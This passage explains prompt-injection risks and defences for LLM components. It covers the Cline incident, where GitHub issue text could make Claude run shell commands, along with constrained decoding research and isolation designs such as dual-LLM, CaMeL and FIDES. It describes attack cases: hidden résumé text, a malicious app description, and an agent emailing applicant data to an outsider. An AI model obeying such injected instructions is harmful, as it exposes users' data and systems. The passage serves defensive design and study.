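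Spot checks are even worse at catching deliberate manipulation. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a recruiter who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of picking none of them (0.99⁵⁰). A recruiter who does pick one will see a normal page. Even Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the hidden text had helped anyone, because their data did not include the hiring decisions.

An operator that keeps the model's inputs can rerun them once someone finds the fault. This corrects the labels, but it doesn't recover payments or recall emails already sent.

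### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a component that analysed each new issue in its GitHub project and wrote a first response. The task was narrow, but the model, Anthropic's Claude, could run shell commands, read and write files, and search the web. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing an issue.

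The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the text of an issue could make Claude run a stranger's code. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) reports that the attack worked every time in tests on a copy of Cline's project. Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the component within 30 minutes.

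Cline also began replacing the credentials that authorise new releases. But it deleted the wrong credential for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, an unknown party used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that people downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

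The damage was small. The release differed from the previous one only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without the user's consent. Cline says nobody accessed user data. But the release process also held credentials for Cline's code-editor extensions, which update automatically on many users' computers. Khan warned that an attacker who obtained those credentials could have sent malicious software to millions of developers.

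It isn't certain that the intruder came in through the issue sorter. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the issue sorter the most obvious way in, but doesn't claim proof. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the link as established, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" used this route. The flaw was real either way, and three missing limits made it dangerous.

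The model could run shell commands and change files, but it didn't need either ability to read issues and reply to them. Khan recommended allowing it only to read files and use a few GitHub commands. Cline had restricted the component's GitHub permissions to reading the code and writing to issues, but those permissions didn't limit everything the model could do with a shell.

The issue sorter and the release process also shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. The issue sorter had no access to the release credentials (Willison, 2026), but it could affect files in the cache, and a job that had the credentials later used files from there.

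Those credentials belonged to the job that published nightly test versions, but they could also publish the production versions that ordinary users install. This was because the two marketplaces for Cline's extensions tied a credential to the publisher rather than to a single product, and on npm the test and production versions belonged to the same package.

Without shell access, the model could have done little worse than write a bad reply to a malicious issue. A separate cache would have closed this route to the release process, and separate credentials would have limited the damage to test versions. Only the first of these precautions concerns the model, and the other two are ordinary security practice for any automated job that handles text from strangers.

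Cline prompted Claude to act as a first responder for issues. But a model's tools and surroundings determine what it can do, however narrow its instructions are. Cline now describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and says that any future automation will be read-only and have no shell.

### Was the issue sorter ever a bounded component?

A defender of bounded components could reply that Cline's issue sorter was an agent, so its failure is not evidence about them. The five questions used earlier to classify a deployment largely support this reply. The answers for the issue sorter match those for the unattended component in the earlier table. Only the sorter's history was restricted, because each issue started a new run.

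The reply is therefore right about the classification, but that would not have helped Cline's maintainers, who presumably didn't think they were offering strangers a general-purpose agent. Their component had one job and no chat window. People could learn what it was able to do from the settings that listed its tools, but not from the description of its task.

The same reply works less well for the GitHub jobs that used *ai-inference*, whose models had no tools and received no results. A defender could correctly say that these were not bounded either, because they returned free text and a script acted on it. But if people reclassify every component that fails as unbounded, the claim that bounded components are safe becomes true by definition and doesn't help predict which systems will fail.

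A résumé ranker is a fairer test of a bounded component. Suppose ordinary code accepts only a ranking of ten names from the model. The ranker has a fixed output format and no tools, history or feedback, so the only thing left open is who can write its input. One sentence added to a résumé could still move a candidate up four places. Bounded components can therefore fail, but the worst this one can do is produce an unfair shortlist, whereas the model embedded at Cline put Cline's software releases within a stranger's reach. An unfair shortlist still seriously harms an applicant who loses an interview because of it.

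## How can a model's output be limited to a fixed form?

Developers can ask for a fixed form, or schema, in the prompt, check each reply with ordinary code and try again if the check fails. Constrained decoding instead prevents errors of form by blocking every token that would break the schema at each step of generation, so any output the model completes is valid. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, in the company's tests, training alone got one model to match complicated schemas 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

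### How constrained decoding works

Most schemas describe JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with a value. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Some tools instead use a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Either works for a short form. OpenAI chose a grammar because a state machine can't generally keep track of brackets nested to any depth.

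The software then follows the output as it grows. After each token, its position in the grammar determines which tokens may come next. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly simplified, the new probability of a token *s* is

P_C(*s*) = P(*s*) / Z if *s* is allowed, and 0 if it is not,

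where P(*s*) is the model's own probability for that token, given everything before it, and Z is the sum of P over all the allowed tokens.

In version A of the shop, the output might begin with a field called "intent", whose six possible values include "refund" and "exchange". With slightly simplified tokens, the first steps look like this:

| Output so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` |
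| `{` | `"intent"` |
| `{"intent"` | `:` |
| `{"intent":` | `"` |
| `{"intent":"` | the start of any of the six intents |
| `{"intent":"refund` | `"` |

Suppose that in the fifth row the model gives a probability of 30% to "refund", 10% to "exchange", and a total of 60% to words that don't begin any of the six intents. Then Z is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so "refund" rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% and "exchange" to 25%. The model can't open with "Sure, I can help", whatever the customer writes.

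The guarantee has exceptions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current guides, both titled *Structured outputs*, warn that a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches its length limit partway through. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values listed in the schema, so code that expects "Refund request" should also accept "Refund Request". *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that whoever controls the schema can steer the model, so operators must keep outsiders from supplying or altering it.

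### When the right answer is not on the list

Blocking tokens one at a time can also produce an answer that originally had a low probability. Suppose a parcel came three weeks late, but the shop's list of reasons includes "arrived damaged" and "never delivered" and nothing about lateness. The model starts the reason with "arrived" 60% of the time, and would then continue with "late" in 90% of cases and "damaged" in 10%. It starts with "never" the other 40% of the time, and continues with "delivered" in 90% of those cases. "Arrived damaged" therefore had a probability of 6%, compared with 36% for "never delivered". Blocking "late" leaves "damaged" as the only way to continue after "arrived", which raises the probability of "arrived damaged" to 60%.

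Without blocking, the model would write "arrived damaged" 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1) and "never delivered" 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). With blocking, it still starts with "arrived" 60% of the time, but "damaged" is then the only allowed continuation, so the shop records a damaged parcel 60% of the time. If the software instead chose between complete valid answers in proportion to their original probabilities, it would choose "arrived damaged" only about 14% of the time (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36)).

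*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this difference between blocking token by token and choosing among whole valid outputs. For long outputs, the second method takes too much computation to carry out exactly, though researchers have developed approximations. The prompt would normally list the permitted reasons, so a gap as large as the one in the example should be rare. But the example shows that blocking can give the shop a valid record of damage that never happened, a problem that a perfect validity score would not reveal. Without blocking, "arrived late" would have failed the shop's check, and someone could have added the missing reason to the list.

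### How much can a restricted output carry?

Output formats differ in how much information they can carry, which is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Version A has 960 possible outputs, so one output can carry at most log₂ 960, or about 9.9 bits. A free reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits. Real replies carry less because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but even a small fraction of 3,300 bits is enough for a password or a false promise.

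The main benefit of so few outputs is that the shop can list them all and decide in advance what each should trigger. If its rules treat every order alike, one person could review all 6 × 8 = 48 combinations of intent and reason in an afternoon, whereas the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible free replies are too many for anyone to review.

A small output can still leak information over many calls. If a component's input contains a secret, an injection could make the component choose values that depend on part of that secret. Over 1,000 calls, version A's three fields could carry up to about 9,900 bits, or some 1,200 characters of ordinary text, to anyone who could see them. But version A's model receives only the customer's own message and orders, so there is little to steal. If the customer learns only whether the refund went through, each request reveals at most one bit. Developers of other components can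 get similar protection by keeping secrets out of the input, hiding the raw output and limiting the number of calls.

A single free-text field removes most of this restriction. A "notes" field of up to 50 tokens could carry about 830 bits, more than 80 times as much as the other three fields together, and nobody could list its possible values in advance. If the output goes to a second model, a sentence also leaves far more room for an instruction than a value from a fixed list does.

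Restricting a model's output to a few bits limits how much information it can leak, but the output can still cause harm. For example, a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but it may approve a large payment.

### Valid in form, wrong in content

A schema check establishes only that the output has the right form. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a valid database query can still retrieve the wrong data, and that JSON can fit its schema but contain false information.

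In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often output that fits a schema contains wrong values. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with a reference answer. GPT-5.4's output passed the schema check 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its replies were right in every field. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one case, the output had "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error no schema check would catch.

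These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Singh and colleagues counted a value as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so "United States" scored nothing where the reference had "American", and correct items in the wrong order also failed. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. Even so, strict scoring can't easily explain such a wide gap between valid and correct output, especially on the transcripts.

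Tests on small models show more clearly what blocking can and can't repair. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Each model did 14 tasks, including generating JSON, following a given schema, calling functions and extracting data from things like receipts. It did each task once without constraints and once with each of two constrained-decoding tools, Outlines and XGrammar, for a total of 210 runs.

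Chavan scored form and content separately. For extraction, the content score was the share of fields with the right value. For function calls, half the score was for choosing the right functions and half for including the required parameters.

| Model | Valid form, unconstrained | Valid form, either tool | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
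| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Constrained decoding eliminated all formatting errors and many content errors. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, when the schema required a number. Once the software blocked the quotation mark, the models wrote the prices correctly. With XGrammar, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model outscored the unconstrained model three times its size, but not the larger model with the same constraint.

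Blocking invalid output didn't help when the model had missed part of the task. One request required a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B only ever produced the search. The schema allowed a single call, so the search alone was valid and nothing was blocked. A schema that required both calls would have forced the model to produce an email, but perhaps not a useful one. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although its email's body was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

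With only 14 tasks, one task is worth about 7 percentage points, so the exact scores mean little. The content scoring is also lenient, since an empty email got full marks. The two kinds of failure are more informative than the averages because, at any model size, the malformed price would need a constraint and the forgotten email would need a better model or prompt.

### Do format limits make models reason worse?

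Some researchers have found that requiring a fixed format makes answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on simple puzzles. When Ray only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. Enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised the share of valid outputs to 100% but cut the share of right answers to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

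Ray's second test looks more like a real product. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether the prompt asked for the format or software enforced it, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with enforcement. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, one request was for 30 minutes but the entry had 180, which a calendar program would accept.

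A proof by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that blocking does not itself make a correct answer less likely. Suppose the correct answer is among the permitted outputs, and the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same. Blocking divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by that step's Z, which is never more than 1, so the probability of the whole answer cannot fall. In the late-parcel example, if the parcel had never come, blocking would have raised the probability of the right answer from 36% to 40%. It would also have raised the probability of a wrong answer from 6% to 60%, so the proof does not rule out a large increase in errors that look valid.

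The unconstrained entries in Ray's calendar test were already valid, so if the proof applies to that test, something other than the ban on invalid entries must have caused the drop. The enforced version may have used a different prompt, or required spacing or a field order different from what the model would have written.

Experiments that separate the possible causes mostly suggest that asking for a format in the prompt reduces accuracy more than blocking tokens does. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. All six open-weight models reasoned less accurately on average when they had to use a format such as JSON or XML. Asking for the format in the prompt, with a grammar and examples, lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while blocking tokens lowered it by 1.6. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 open models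 and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and output format stayed the same. Ruling out impossible answers gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%.

Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored no lower on average with JSON. But Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score on hard mathematics problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. The two results can be reconciled because Fan's prompt required a long form with many fields, and 49% of the replies hit the length limit, usually before reaching the right answer. Quadrupling the limit raised the score to 84.0%, and a simple form with one field for reasoning caused no loss. Fan tested only requests for a format and the looser output modes that companies offer, not constrained decoding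 itself.

Stronger models may still lose a little accuracy on the hardest problems. In Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without JSON, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on math competition problems. This difference of seven problems out of 133 could be due to chance.

A format hurts accuracy most when it leaves the model no room to reason. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 56% of Fan's hard problems when it could write freely and 17% when the form had space only for the answer. Adding a field for reasoning raised that to 59%. Lee and colleagues let the model answer freely, then asked it to put the answer into the required format. In the open-weight models they tested, this did significantly better than the one-step method in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in only two, but it requires a second call.

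A component can therefore reason in free text and still have a restricted output, as long as code discards the reasoning and passes on only the fields. If the reasoning is itself a field, it has to come before the answer. OpenAI's models write fields in the order the schema lists them, but Anthropic's write all the required fields first, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer, too late to help. For version A of the shop, the loss is probably negligible with any recent model, because sorting a refund request takes little reasoning.

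### Checks that a schema can't make

Depending on the provider, some schema rules need separate code to enforce them. OpenAI lets developers set a minimum and maximum for a number, and blocks values outside that range. Anthropic's API doesn't accept such limits. Most of the company's programming tools move them into the field's description, where they are only advice to the model, and some also check the reply afterwards. A developer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic could lose a limit without noticing.

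A range limit catches impossible values but not plausible mistakes. Ray's 180-minute meeting would pass any sensible limit. Code could catch it by checking that the number in the field also appears in the request, although this would also reject a correct entry of 30 for "half an hour".

Other checks need the operator's own records. The schema can ensure that the model picks one of the customer's orders, but not that the parcel has arrived or that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. If the model records "arrived damaged" for a parcel that hasn't been delivered, the shop's code can compare that entry with the delivery records and send the case to an employee. This check doesn't need a model, so an injection can't influence it.

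A schema also needs a way to record that there is no good answer. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a program that apparently sent the model no message and received filler values such as the year 1970. One reply recommends giving the model a second permitted form, labelled "insufficient_info", so that code can detect the problem.

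Version A could reserve one of its six intents and one of its eight reasons for "cannot tell", which would keep the number of outputs at 960. Adding "none of these" to the list of orders would raise the number to 6 × 21 × 8 = 1,008, which would barely reduce security. Without that option, a customer who writes about an order from three years ago would get a decision about one of the 20 recent orders. The option helps only if the model uses it, so developers need to test it with unclear and irrelevant messages.

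A component that queries a database needs both a schema for the model's output and parameterised queries. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole query, so it is safer for the model to fill in a form and for ordinary code to build the query from it. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, the model chooses from one table, seven columns and six comparison signs, and supplies the values to search for. The code can then pass those values to the database as parameters.

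Parameters generally can't stand in for table or column names, so those names need to come from a fixed list. OpenAI's example uses such a list for the columns a query returns, but accepts any text as a column name in the search conditions. If a developer copied the example and pasted that text into a query, SQL injection would be possible again, even though every output fitted the schema. The code should check those names against the same list. It should also add the customer's account number itself, taken from the login, because a query that fits the schema can still return another customer's orders.

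## How can a system keep untrusted text from choosing its actions?

A fixed output format is enough protection for version A of the shop, whose model fills in three fields and stops. An assistant that reads a stranger's email and then sends one of its own needs more, because the stranger's email may contain instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with effects outside the model. They apply the same principle to the model's output, which should not leak private data, for example inside a link, or manipulate another model later.

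Willison, commenting on the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, recommends assuming that an attacker who gets any text into a model's context controls everything the model produces next, including its tool calls. A designer who assumes this can work out what the model's output could affect instead of estimating how well the model resists attacks.

### Why not train the model to tell the difference?

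In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, published in June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar argue that training can never guarantee safety. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word gets the same embedding whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Anything inside the model that tries to recognise the source of a passage must therefore rely on differences in how trusted and untrusted text tend to look. If both kinds are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

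½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds look identical to the model and 1 if they never look alike. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

A language model computes its decision to call a tool from a weighted sum over everything in its context, including untrusted text. If it gave that text no weight, it could not answer questions about it. An attacker can also write the same command in endless ways, such as in another language or with meaningless characters added, while training covers only a finite number of them. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

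The theorem applies only if trusted and untrusted text go through the same computation, nothing enforces a permanent boundary between them, and the model makes the decision. It also assumes that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's deeper layers. The evidence for this assumption comes from measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which separated the two kinds partly but never fully.

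This result is weaker than the word "impossible" in the researchers' conclusion suggests. For almost anything a model learns, finite training can't certify perfect behaviour, and the proof doesn't show that every model has a practical weakness. When the researchers tried five known attacks on two small models, both refused all five. Their formal property also requires only that a model treat differently worded versions of the same text alike, so a model that obeyed every hidden command would satisfy it. The argument is still a good reason not to rely only on a model's judgment to protect a bank account. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which code outside the model authorises the actions, as in the designs below.

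### Two models, one of them in quarantine

Operating systems had a similar problem with programs that need high privileges but also process data from strangers. In 2003, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how to split such a program in two. Their example was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. A large part without privileges handles the incoming data and can ask a small privileged part to perform a short list of operations. An attacker who takes over the large part can still request only those operations. *V4 — Dual LLM*, an undated web page, lists other forerunners, including browser sandboxes and the 1975 principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task needs.

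Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a similar split for language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can choose actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

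1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller inserts the text.

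If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. But the email can still corrupt the summary. Willison warns that a malicious summary could persuade the user to copy private data, in disguised form, to an attacker's website.

The privileged model may directly receive a value that code has checked against a fixed list. How much more it can safely receive is a matter of judgment. For a coding assistant that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model reduce the documentation to a strict description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that 30 characters is short enough, because a function's name could still read like an order to delete files.

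The dual-model design can't handle a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the privileged model would have to read the list to know what to do. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes software more complicated. The design also stops protecting the system if a developer later adds a feature that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

### Fixed actions and fixed plans

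The dual-model design is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The strictest is the action selector described earlier, which never shows the model the results of the actions it picks. Version A of the shop is close to this pattern. The model never reads web pages or files, so text in them can't influence it, though the user's message can still lead to a wrong choice. The pattern can't handle tasks that require the model to see a result. For example, an assistant limited to prepared commands could not find all the tax documents on a computer and move them into one folder unless a developer had already written a command for that.

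In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The model plans to read today's calendar and then email John Doe. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan is already fixed. But the attacker can change the wording of the email, so John Doe could receive a request to approve a payment, sent from the user's real account.

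The plan protects the choice of recipient only because the user named him. If the user instead asks the assistant to "notify my regular collaborators" about a vacation, the assistant has to work out the recipients from past emails and meetings, so untrusted text could influence the addresses too.

A fixed plan can also be dangerous if its tools are powerful. If an assistant plans to search for files and move them, an injection could make it move confidential files to a public folder without departing from that plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) therefore recommends combining the pattern with least privilege and with sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. The pattern also rules out tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. For example, an assistant that answers questions from a database could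 not decide to run another query after seeing its first results.

### One model for each document

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model processes each document and returns a restricted result, and another step combines the results. The invoice program described earlier works this way, with one model per file. The combining step can be ordinary code, or it can be a model with tools if code has first checked that every result is, for example, a number or a yes or no.

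The pattern stops one document from affecting how the model treats others, but a document can still mislead the model about its own contents. In résumé screening, a candidate could no longer get the model to mark down everyone else, but the added sentence that moved a candidate up four places in the experiment described earlier could still raise that candidate's own score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of harm because, as with the invoices, an attacker could often achieve the same without an injection, for example by writing a glowing product review.

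Map-reduce suits tasks that split into independent pieces. It is a poor fit for finding contradictions between two contracts, because no model reads both. It also loses any information the restricted result leaves out. If a shop reduces each product review to categories such as "good price" and "easy to use", a complaint about a fire hazard disappears unless someone included a category for it.

### Programs instead of plans

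The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list of actions with a program. For the calendar request, the privileged model would write three lines of code that read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to John Doe. A program can also contain loops and conditions, so it can handle a request such as "email me if any meeting today starts before nine". Untrusted text can then affect which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

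As with a fixed plan, an injection in the calendar can still change the wording of the email. The pattern also fails when the model can't foresee the steps. Repairing a faulty program, for instance, usually means reading an error message and then deciding what to try.

### Deleting the user's words

Context minimisation deals with injections in the user's own message, which the other patterns mostly don't address. The system uses the message to choose a query or an action, then deletes it before the model writes a reply. The car dealer's chatbot described earlier is one example. In another, a patient describes symptoms to a model, which summarises them and consults a medical database or a doctor. The system removes the patient's words before the model explains the diagnosis, so the patient can't make the model attribute something absurd to the doctor.

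An injection could survive in the model's summary of the symptoms. The system can delete the summary as well, but then the explanation can't refer to anything the patient said. Or it can restrict the summary to a form with no free text, which works if the form covers the patient's symptoms. Neither measure stops a patient from making the model record the wrong symptoms.

### Tracking where each value came from

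A fixed program controls which actions happen, but not what data they use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich addressed this weakness in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison explains CaMeL with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The privileged model might write a program that finds the meeting notes, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.

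If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may extract the attacker's address instead. The program would then send the document to the wrong person, even though its steps are the ones the user wanted.

CaMeL prevents this by recording where each value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and keeps these records. When the program calculates one value from another, the record carries over to the new value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their records, then allows or denies the call.

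In the example, a policy could require that every recipient already have permission to read the document. The attacker lacks that permission, so the interpreter would block the email. The same policy would not stop an attacker from substituting the name of another document Bob may read. To prevent that, the operator would need a rule restricting where the document's name may come from. That rule would also block the legitimate request, which has to take the name from the notes.

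### Labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies information-flow control, a long-established method of labelling data and restricting where it may go. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe giving each piece of data an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES and CaMeL both implement Willison's dual-model design.

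Combined data gets the stricter label. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read the other, then only Ben and Cal may read the summary.

Code checks two main policies before a tool runs:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if neither the choice of tool nor its inputs depend on untrusted data.
- A tool may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

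Under the second policy alone, an injection could still determine which action the system takes, but it couldn't make the system send a secret to an outsider. Operators can also set different rules for different inputs, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message to quote an untrusted web page.

Under these rules, once an ordinary assistant's model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and the first policy blocks the assistant's consequential actions. To avoid this, FIDES puts a tool's result into a variable, as in Willison's design, but only if reading the result would make the model's context less trusted or more secret. The model can still read everything else.

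When a task depends on what a hidden text says, the model can send a query to a quarantined model and use constrained decoding to fix the form of the answer. FIDES adds the answer's type to the label, so an operator can allow a single yes or no from an untrusted email to influence a particular action. The model can also open the variable and read the text itself, but it then loses access to actions that require trusted context.

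Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague takes the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain, so the model never has to read them. Completing the tasks in a to-do app takes different calls depending on the tasks. If strangers can add tasks, a system that completes them has to let the strangers' text determine its actions, however it arranges its variables.

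FIDES doesn't stop every leak. If an assistant emails a clinic only when a private file contains a certain diagnosis, anyone who sees that it sent an email learns something about the file. Preventing all such leaks would require blocking almost every publicly visible action after the assistant has read a secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, so they control only the data that tools pass on directly.

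In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes an assistant that sorts GitHub issues, much like Cline's. A malicious issue contains an instruction to publish the project's secrets in a comment. Even if the assistant follows the instruction and reads the secret file, it can't post the contents, because they are labeled "private" and the commenting tool accepts only public data. An instruction to overwrite a file would also fail, even if the assistant followed it, because the writing tool rejects calls when untrusted text is in the context.

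### Designs that check the whole plan first

CaMeL and FIDES check each tool call when it is about to happen. Two systems from 2026 also check the plan before anything runs.

*ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, is about assistants that use apps from outside developers. A malicious app can attack through its description, before anyone runs it. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to compare fares from two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out, and the planning model in an earlier system, IsolateGPT, followed it.

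The Abstract-Concrete-Execute design has three stages. In the abstract stage, a model reads only the user's request and writes a program using imaginary apps, such as a fare calculator that takes two places and returns a number. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed. In the concrete stage, a model compares each imaginary app with each installed one separately, so that one app's description can't affect another's chances of being chosen. Code then rejects any version of the plan that would send data to an app not cleared to receive it. In the execution stage, each app runs in its own container, with only the data and permissions it needs.

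QuickRide returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, but the program expected a number, so the user saw the correct fare for MetroHail and an error for QuickRide. A malicious app can still return a false number, and the assistant may select that app if its description fits the task. The design also handles only single requests, not continuing conversations.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an earlier check to CaMeL. Suppose a company forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the program tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps, then uses a tool called a model checker to search every path for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description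 of the path and can repair the program.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring every incident ticket to be closed eventually. CaMeL can't easily express such a rule, because its policies apply to one tool call at a time. However, CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs, because it treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, including numbers that could never occur.

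### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL, FIDES and the Abstract-Concrete-Execute design all treat the user's request as trusted. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user has little to gain from attacking it, although Willison points out that someone could trick the user into pasting in malicious text. In version B of the shop, however, the user is a customer who may want an undeserved refund, so the request should not be treated as trusted. CaMeL could protect that customer from instructions hidden in a product review, but the shop would still need its own rules to protect itself from the customer.

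The assumption can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to summarize a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept this text away from their privileged models. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

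The researchers had not set any CaMeL policies, so the experiment shows only that CaMeL failed to protect the plan. A policy against emailing outsiders might still have stopped the leak. They propose sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving privileged model reads only the instructions.

The guarantees also depend on people writing correct labels and policies. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public by default. A developer who forgets to label the tool that reads email therefore leaves the most dangerous input unprotected, and no error alerts them. The opposite default would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled every tool. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept the stricter default.

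Even with perfect policies, the code that tracks the labels can have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two in CaMeL. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a public variable to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if a customer's secret balance is low, and sends an email to an outsider if the variable is still "rich". CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and public, so the email goes out and reveals that the customer is rich.

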